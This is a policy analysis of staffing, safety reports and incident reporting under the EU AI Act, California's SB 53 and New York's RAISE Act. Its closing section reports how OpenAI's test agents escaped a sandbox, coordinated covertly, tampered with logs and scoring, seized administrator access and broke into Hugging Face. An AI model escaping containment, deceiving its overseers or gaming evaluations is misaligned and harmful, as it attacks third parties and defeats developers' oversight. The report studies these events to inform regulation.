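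The office has still hired some strong people. Transformer names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. Some specialists will evidently accept lower pay to do this work, but probably not enough to fill a large unit quickly.

Higher pay would help, but the Commission could do a lot without it. At little expense, it could speed up hiring and publicly commit to ignoring nationality among EU candidates. Opening technical jobs to non-Europeans would widen the pool much further, although some member states would presumably object to foreigners inspecting sensitive systems on the EU's behalf.

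The amended AI Act, which the European Parliament passed by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, now requires the Commission to give the office adequate human, financial and technical resources. "Adequate" is vague, and people who want strict enforcement will read it differently from a budget official. Voss has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 people, and in the autumn of 2026 he was still complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

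### The office's own expertise and its outside advisers

Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for investigating incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where staff need to understand how an agent got out of its test environment. Staff also need biologists to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus, because cybersecurity expertise is less useful there.

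The 60-member scientific panel can fill some of these gaps. Its members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). They advise on systemic risks, which models to classify as posing systemic risk, and evaluation methods. The panel gives a unit of 40 access to specialists in more subjects than it could cover with its own staff.

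But the panel adds much less labour than its size suggests. Its members are independent experts on two-year terms, and they advise national authorities as well as the AI Office. If each of the 60 members gave the office ten working days a year, the total would be 600 days, or the work of about three full-time employees. The panel is therefore better suited to designing a difficult test, or checking the conclusions drawn from one, than to monitoring each company from month to month.

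The lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says he will support the office's work on model testing and evaluation, along with innovation and adoption. According to the Commission, he specialises in the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, which suits the job. An experienced scientist can stop a regulator from using a test that measures the wrong thing and can tell lawyers how far they can rely on a result, but one person can't add many hours of testing.

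The office worked for two years without anyone in this post before Abate was appointed. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, from the Centre for Future Generations, criticised the Commission for having filled neither this post nor that of head of AI safety more than 100 days into the office's setup. Both were still vacant in autumn 2025. The office therefore helped produce the code of practice and settled much of its approach to supervision without the two people meant to lead its technical work.

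Some evidence suggests that the staff coped. Mätzler, a lawyer for the regulated companies, reviewed the AI Office's first formal requests for information and concluded that the office "has done its homework". He has no obvious reason to flatter the regulator, although he might want his clients to take its letters seriously. But he was assessing the office's questions, and judging the companies' answers is harder than writing good questions.

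### Tools and computing power

Officials who want to test a frontier model need money for computing and people to build the test environment. A test may require an agent to work for hours on a simulated company network, and testers must repeat it many times because one failure doesn't prove that the agent can't do the task.

The AI Office can avoid the cost of buying chips because its legal powers let it test a model on the provider's own infrastructure. But it then depends on the company's engineers to set up and maintain the access. The company may also learn roughly what the testers are doing from the amount of computing they use, even with logging switched off. A regulator with its own hardware could run a copy of the weights in private, but it would then have to protect an extremely valuable file from theft.

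In the financial statement from November 2025, the Commission described the office's IT tools for supporting the AI Act as mostly in development or not yet launched. It hoped to extend them to handling cases, registering AI systems and exchanging information with other authorities. It budgeted nothing for new IT and planned to move two employees to manage the existing tools. By August 2026 the office had launched online channels for complaints and tips. These tools help officials organise evidence, but they don't test models.

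The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may be able to help the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández reports that ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and that Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. Access would let European experts study a very capable model without using the AI Office's formal powers. But Anthropic made the offer voluntarily and presumably set the terms.

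### California's ten posts

The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's 2026–27 budget requests for SB 53. Cal OES would get two posts and $618,000 a year. The California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get eight posts and $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million in later years. In March 2026, the committee's staff recommended that legislators decide on both requests later, so the final amounts may differ.

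Two posts is a tiny share of the agency's 1,914. In the same budget, the governor requested three posts and $668,000 for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for rescuing household pets during evacuations. The comparison is a little unfair, because hundreds of local governments need help with pets and SB 53 covers only a few companies, but it does show that the state treats the SB 53 work as a minor administrative task. The two posts are for setting up one channel for reports of critical safety incidents and another for confidential risk summaries, according to the agenda.

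If eight large developers each sent Cal OES a summary every three months, it would receive 32 a year, plus any incident reports. Two people could probably keep up with reading these, but judging them would be harder. If a developer wrote that an internal model "showed limited ability to evade monitoring", a reader would need to know how the developer tested this, and whether the test was hard enough, to decide whether the finding was reassuring. Cal OES oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff might be able to help with questions about hacking.

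The eight posts at the Department of Justice are for lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in its Consumer Protection Section, and the department also expects to pay outside consultants, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). It told legislators that it would need new money to implement the law. Its estimate covered reviewing incident reports, investigating and suing, but the final law gave much of the reporting work to Cal OES, so the department may have slightly more time for investigations than it planned if it gets all eight posts.

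In another item on the budget agenda, the department requested two lawyers and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling, and expected them to run one or two cases at a time, each taking around three years. A case about a frontier model would probably be harder, and the defendant would be richer than most gambling sites. On that basis, the SB 53 team could perhaps manage two or three lawsuits at once, so it would have to choose which companies to sue.

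Money for other cases may also be tight. California puts penalties from unfair competition cases into a fund that the Attorney General can use for consumer protection investigations. The state borrowed $280 million from the fund over two years, and the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee projected that the fund's balance would fall from $216 million to $1.9 million in 2026–27. The governor proposed to pay for the SB 53 posts from the state's general budget, so they wouldn't depend on this fund. But the Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law, and a long case with expert witnesses could be expensive.

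California may eventually have a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. SB 53 provides for a plan for the cluster, called CalCompute, but the state can build it only if legislators fund it. Its supporters intended it for academics and start-ups. Nothing obvious prevents the Attorney General from asking a university team to repeat a company's test on the cluster, but the team would still need the company's model.

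### New York's new office

New York's AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, will assess large developers and publish annual reports, according to Government Technology's *New York's New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*. The article does not give the office's budget or number of staff positions.

Placing the office in this department could help with both funding and expertise. The department recovers most of its operating costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, and New York could likewise charge AI developers, so that the office's budget grew with its work. The department has also enforced cybersecurity rules for banks since 2017, so its staff include people who know how to question a company about its security, though they will know less about evaluating AI models. New York could hire specialists in evaluation from a larger pool than Brussels can, because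 it need not limit itself to European citizens, but it would also have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

### Whether a regulator could borrow the UK institute's findings

The UK's AI Security Institute is the obvious model for a government team with technical skill. Transformer reported that in August 2025 it had around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, which is more technical staff than the entire AI safety unit in Brussels had a year later. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The institute began with £100 million (about $135 million), compared with $55 million for the AI Office.

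The institute also avoided many of the hiring obstacles found in Brussels. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy. The Centre for Future Generations calculated that, within three months of being founded, the institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies.

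The UK institute has never had to do a regulator's job, such as preparing evidence for a court, answering a company's legal objections or processing compliance documents from dozens of providers. Its staff can spend their time on research, which probably also makes the jobs more attractive. The AI Office couldn't copy the institute completely without neglecting some of its own legal duties.

The AI Office could use the institute's work, though. If a provider has told the office that its model is weak at hacking, and the institute publishes a finding that the model can break into a well-defended company network, the office has outside evidence that contradicts the provider's claim. It could demand an explanation, or run its own evaluation, without having spent months building the test. California's Attorney General could use the same finding to decide what to ask for in a subpoena.

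Borrowing the institute's test results works less well at the last step of a case, when a company faces a fine. The company would ask which version of the model the institute tested, with which safeguards, and how often the model succeeded. The Commission would need the underlying records to answer, but the institute may have promised the developer to keep some of them confidential. Most of the institute's tests also measure what a model can do, which isn't always what the law regulates. For example, a developer could comply with every duty to assess and limit the danger even if its model is good at hacking.

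Regular sharing might reduce what the institute learns, because AI companies give it access to their models by agreement. If they came to expect that its results would lead to fines in Brussels or lawsuits in San Francisco, some would give it less access, or none until after release. The institute could reasonably respond by sharing its methods freely and its unpublished results only in serious cases. The methods are probably more valuable to the AI Office, which has the legal power to demand access but lacks the people to develop every test itself.

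The EU and the UK both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the United States, Japan and South Korea. Christoph notes that the network is developing common approaches to testing and documentation. Virkkunen has also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. If the members agree on how to run a test, the EU's AI Office could more easily reproduce a British result and rely on its own result in a case.

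### Whether a small team is enough

The usual defence of small teams is that the laws cover few companies. A rough check for the EU is to compare the number of enforcement staff with the number of providers. The safety unit has 36 people, and both enforcement units together have 71, which would rise to 111 with 40 more posts. The number of providers with systemic-risk models is less certain, but ten is a reasonable guess. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code of practice, but many of them probably don't build such models, and Meta, which does build large models, hasn't signed.

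| Staff counted | Per provider, if 10 providers | Per provider, if 27 providers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety unit (36) | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Both enforcement units (71) | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Both units plus 40 posts (111) | 11.1 | 4.1 |

The most relevant figure for frontier safety is 3.6 specialists per company, because the safety unit does the technical work and the heavier duties apply only to the smaller group of companies. That is a respectable number. They could read everything a company publishes, get to know its engineers and notice if its safety reports get vaguer from one year to the next.

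The calculation looks worse if it counts models instead of companies. Suppose each of the ten providers releases four important models or upgrades a year, and each evaluator spends half of 200 working days on testing and the rest on meetings, documents and management. The unit would then have 3,600 working days for 40 releases, or 90 days per release, which is about a month's work for a team of four or five people. The European Commission lists five kinds of systemic risk, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents to threats to fundamental rights. Dividing the 90 days evenly among them would leave 18 days for each kind of risk.

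In 18 days, a specialist could repeat one of the developer's tests to check the result, but she would struggle to design a new test, build its environment and find out why the model behaved as it did. If the Commission also opened investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and assigned six evaluators to each, the average time available for every other release would fall from 90 days to 60.

Each developer has far more specialists than the regulator, as critics of small teams also point out, but this matters less for routine checks than it seems to. Tax inspectors don't need to outnumber a company's accountants, because they can examine a few transactions in detail and the company doesn't know which ones they will choose. The AI Office can check safety claims the same way. It can also reuse a test on the next model, although it has to keep making its tests harder as models improve.

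The staffing imbalance between large developers and the AI Office matters much more in a dispute. A large developer can assign 50 engineers to explain why a damaging result is misleading, and the AI Office must understand their explanation well enough to accept or reject it. Christoph notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff to draw on and years of experience with EU competition cases. The AI Office has neither, so it will probably have to concentrate on one or two difficult cases at a time.

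The argument that a small team is enough is therefore fairly convincing for monitoring but much weaker for verification. With its present staff, the AI Office could examine perhaps five or six releases a year in depth, if it spent most of its testing time on them. For the rest, it would have to rely mainly on developers' own reports.

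## Developers' own safety reports as evidence of compliance

A regulator can use a developer's own reports to check whether the company published what it had to and whether its documents agree with one another. The reports are much weaker evidence that the company ran the tests it describes, or that the results were as good as it claims. In 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, twice used OpenAI's own documents to accuse the company of breaking SB 53.

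### What developers must write and who reads it

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks online. An official can check whether a framework covers all ten required topics and compare it with the previous version to see which promises have changed. She can also judge how firm the promises are, but she can't tell from the framework alone whether staff keep them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework it maintains under the EU's code of practice.

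The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies usually publish with a new model. An official can compare the report's date with the release date and check the report against the framework for missing assessments. To judge whether a summary is fair, the official would need the full results, which the company doesn't have to publish.

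Developers send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use through a secure portal. The portal's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the center's staff may see the summaries. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues, has since moved to Cal OES, so the agency has at least one person who knows the law well.

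An official at Cal OES can check that a summary arrived on time, although a developer may replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule". The official can also compare the summary with earlier ones and with the developer's framework, which must cover internal use. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for a summary, and OpenAI's framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. If Cal OES received nothing about a model like B, which engineers used in-house and nobody assessed, it would struggle to tell from that wording whether OpenAI had promised to assess it.

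The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public transparency reports with the EU's rules, under which developers disclose similar information directly to regulators. For each covered model, OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report that gives the results of its risk assessment, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what could make that judgement out of date. OpenAI commits to updating the report if something, such as a serious incident, materially undermines its reasoning, and to considering an update every six months for its most capable models. An official at the AI Office can compare the report with later events and ask why it stayed the same if an incident became public. To see the test data behind the report, the official would need to make a formal request for information.

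### The argument for relying on these reports

The argument for accepting developers' own safety reports as evidence of compliance is roughly that developers know more about their models than any official does, that the state can hold them to what they put in writing, and that they have good reason to write the truth because the law punishes false statements.

A developer almost certainly knows more about its model than anyone else, but it may still not know enough to be sure of the risks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. In its later framework, the company describes most of its measures of loss of control as exploratory. These honest admissions improve a report, but they also show that a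 regulator is sometimes reading the company's best guess.

Companies also don't always share what they know. A Stanford group scores AI companies on transparency, and the average score fell in the year before SB 53 took effect, according to CalMatters. The group includes Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that shaped the law. The decline is a reason to make reporting compulsory, as SB 53 does, but it also suggests that some companies will disclose only what they have to.

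The state can hold a company to its written promises only if they are precise enough for officials to tell when the company has broken them. OpenAI's framework includes some firm promises, such as to publish material changes within 30 days and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment", and says only that it "may" consult outside experts. An official could easily show that OpenAI published a change late, but could hardly prove that its holistic judgment was wrong.

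An earlier draft of California's bill required each large developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the California Legislature's record of the bill's history, but the final law has no such requirement. In the EU, signatories of the code of practice commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, according to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That phrase is vague too, but it allows the AI Office to compare a company's promises with the best in the industry, so a company can't meet the standard just by keeping weak promises.

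### The ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban covers unpublished statements too, such as a false summary sent confidentially to Cal OES.

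The good-faith exception protects a statement only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company writes that its tests found no sign that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If its scientists ran a sensible test that later turned out to be too easy to pass, the exception protects the company. If the employee who wrote the statement believed it but had never looked at the results, she acted in good faith but probably not reasonably, so the exception wouldn't apply. If the company left out a second test that it knew had gone badly, the statement could be misleading even though it was literally true.

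These cases would look identical in the report. To tell them apart, the Attorney General would need the test records and the messages between the people who wrote it. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether the state or the company has to prove that the exception applies.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum penalty would be less than 0.2% of that. For a company that expected a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty for one false statement would be at most $100,000. Damage to its reputation or a lawsuit under other laws would probably be a stronger deterrent.

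The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones. A start-up that had raised enough money to train a frontier model but had earned little so far could therefore break the ban without facing a civil penalty under SB 53.

A ban on false statements may also lead companies to say less, since lawyers can advise them against giving interviews or publishing blog posts. The compulsory reports limit this effect because large developers must summarise their risk assessments. However, the reports do less to stop companies from leaving out the details that a reader would check for mistakes.

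### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework, an earlier safety policy, not to release a model with a "high" risk rating until it had put safeguards in place. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without some of the safeguards the rating required.

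*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the missing measures were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous". It said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model didn't show such autonomy in its tests, and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

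The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure about the model's autonomy, because it had admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. An earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

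OpenAI's position is weakest on timing, because it published its interpretation of the rule when it released the model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. Under SB 53, it could have amended its framework first. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The framework's ambiguity could still help OpenAI in court. If the state accused it of making a false statement about compliance, the company could argue that its reading was reasonable and that it acted in good faith. The good-faith exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, but a judge would first have to decide what the framework required. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. It does require courts to interpret the law "liberally" to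 achieve its purposes, which might favour the stricter reading.

The dispute produced no public ruling on what the promise meant. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Three months later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. The disputed promise is in a different document, so it is now less clear whether breaking it would violate the law. But OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and a lawyer for the state could use that wording to argue that both are binding.

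### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September 2026, was about OpenAI's new framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the complaint accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The framework described three risk tiers and four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the three system cards had sections for the four categories.

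OpenAI told the reporters it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The complaint about missing tiers is stronger for some categories than for others. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and never explicitly promises to publish them. Its framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, so a missing tier there proves little. For cyber offence, a reader can roughly infer the tier, because a "critical" model can carry out advanced attacks by itself and the framework describes tier three in similar terms.

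The missing assessment for loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no such category, so an assessment under it can't easily substitute. In the newer framework, OpenAI writes that it currently estimates how severe and how likely this kind of harm is. If OpenAI assessed the three models for loss of control, it owed the public a summary, with or without a tier. If it didn't assess them, it probably broke its own framework. It might still argue that other results in the system cards, such as tests for deception, already cover loss of control.

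No court appears to have ruled on either complaint. In late September, the California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. The lawsuit that followed in November centres on the Hugging Face attack.

Three weeks before the second complaint, OpenAI also called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A smaller amendment could prevent disputes like these two by requiring each transparency report to list the safeguards and assessments that the framework calls for and show where the company describes each one. Companies could still make weak promises, but they would have to explain what those promises meant for each model.

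### What an outside reader can catch

The Midas Project found both problems by comparing documents. In February it could show that OpenAI had rated a model as high risk and had not described certain safeguards. It couldn't determine whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, because the full test records and the Safety Advisory Group's discussions were inside the company. If OpenAI had written that all the safeguards were in place, the Midas Project would have found no contradiction, even if the statement were false.

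When outsiders check developers' reports against their own safety frameworks, a developer that lies carefully is safer than an honest one with untidy paperwork, because it makes sure that the two match. An honest developer that forgets a section or publishes an awkward admission can face accusations in the press.

The California Attorney General's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its control of experimental tests. Nobody could have checked this allegation by reading the company's assurances, and outsiders had little reason to doubt them until OpenAI's agents had spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face.

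Once an incident makes some facts public, outsiders can compare them with the company's promises. In July, Johnston told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of OpenAI's policy, the models in the attack had reached the "critical" level. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about whether they had. Johnston may well have been right, but OpenAI had the evidence needed to settle the question.

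Readers can also find some omissions. Because OpenAI had listed four categories of risk, the Midas Project could check the system cards for each one. This kind of check works only for released models and for subjects that the company put on its own list, so it wouldn't uncover model B.

A complaint like the Midas Project's is most useful to a regulator as a guide to what to ask for. After the February complaint, the Attorney General could have subpoenaed the autonomy tests and the Safety Advisory Group's notes, a much narrower demand than everything about the model. The watchdog's work costs the state nothing, and a small team of lawyers probably wouldn't have time to read every system card as closely.

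### What the public can't see

Developers that redact a published document must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. The law firm ZwillGen, in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), warns companies that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures. It could also prevent comparisons like those the Midas Project made. For example, if a company redacts the number of testing hours it promises, readers cannot tell from its next report whether it fell short.

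The public cannot see the summaries about internal use. They are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 covers critical safety incidents, not these summaries, so the public won't learn even in general terms what they contain. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

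The legislature's reason for secrecy was that releasing this information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is sensible because a frank account of how a model evades monitoring would help someone who wanted to exploit it. A company may also be more candid with two officials than with the public. But secrecy leaves the checking to those officials, and unpublished details can change an expert's opinion. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version of a risk report.

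The internal-use summaries also may not easily reach the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a false one. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports and employees' reports to other state agencies, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. Cal OES could probably still show one to the Attorney General's lawyers on the ground that they "need to know", although a developer might object that the phrase covers only Cal OES's own staff. The legislature should therefore add the summaries to the reports that Cal OES may share.

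## Incident reporting and the incidents it misses

An incident report requires a developer to admit that something went wrong, whereas a safety report describes what the developer expects from its models. For incident reporting to work, the developer must notice the event, judge that it meets the legal definition and report it on time, and the regulator must understand the report and act on it. If the developer's three steps and the regulator's response each had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole process would succeed about 41% of the time.

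The reporting process had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI took more than a week to realise what its agents had done, and a California official later said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

### What developers must report, and how soon

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

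- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

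Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must meet a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Deception is the only event on the list that a company must report even if it causes no harm. Late amendments to the bill limited some of the other categories to events that cause harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's RAISE Act has essentially the same list, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk identically.

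The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets fixed deadlines for the companies that signed it.

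| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | New York's AI office |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery of the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
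| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | As above |

The EU code counts its deadlines from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. California counts its 15 days from when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company could argue that the count doesn't begin until its lawyers have decided that the event qualifies. That argument is harder to make in New York because, in the text published by the State Senate, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

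A California report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to send logs, explain the cause or name anyone affected. The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and follow-up reports until the company has resolved the incident.

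The public will see very little of what developers report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Cal OES must produce an annual report from 2027, but it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the reporting section of SB 53 as reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's annual reports start in 2028, according to IRMI, and will also include any changes to the law that the AI office recommends. The EU code doesn't provide for regular public reports. Because the state laws cover so few developers, Cal OES may have to leave out most of the useful detail to stop readers from guessing which company was involved.

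### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability with exercises in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. It switches off some safeguards for these tests to measure the most the models can do. In July 2026, agents taking a test called ExploitGym worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with fewer safeguards than customers get.

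The warning signs began two months earlier, during training runs in May, when agents that couldn't finish their tasks started leaving notes for one another on an internal server. By 26 May some of them had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

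The agents generated so much activity that the server crashed, and on 5 July responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet see the significance of the messages between agents.

The agents began finding another way out the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems, obtained more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

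Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, according to a letter from 15 state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which AI model had carried it out (Willison, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

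On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The day before, OpenAI had detected agents attacking its research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems.

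In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate for the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm what the agents had done outside those systems. The discovery was also partly luck, because the activity that set off the alert on 19 July wasn't part of the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned what they had done only when Hugging Face's investigators worked it out.

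### Why California said the attack fell below the threshold

Two California legislative committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, said there that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53 (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He didn't go through the definition, but his view is easy to understand for most of it.

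The provision on model weights doesn't cover this incident. The agents stole credentials and code from Hugging Face, but nobody has reported that they took a frontier model's weights, and the provision also requires that the theft injure or kill someone.

The provision on catastrophic risk fits the agents' behaviour but not the damage. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of behaviour in the statute. But nobody died, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the law requires only some "harm" from a catastrophic risk, not the full $1 billion. Even so, a risk of mass death or enormous loss would need to have materialised, and a court would probably not accept that it had.

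The provision on loss of control doesn't apply either. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but this didn't cause death or bodily injury.

The provision on deception comes much closer to applying. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that agents tried to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats, "including trying to tamper with logs" (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Forging credentials to get administrator access also looks like a deceptive way to subvert a developer's controls.

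The exemption covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it would not be enough for OpenAI to reply that all this happened in an evaluation. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure whether models could find and use security flaws in practice targets, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Mission Local (2026) describes SB 53 as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which makes the exemption sound broader than it is.

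The harder question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could point out that it never meant to release the research model and has since locked it away. But the statute covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, and OpenAI itself called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". Each side has a reasonable case, so Snow's conclusion was less certain than it sounded.

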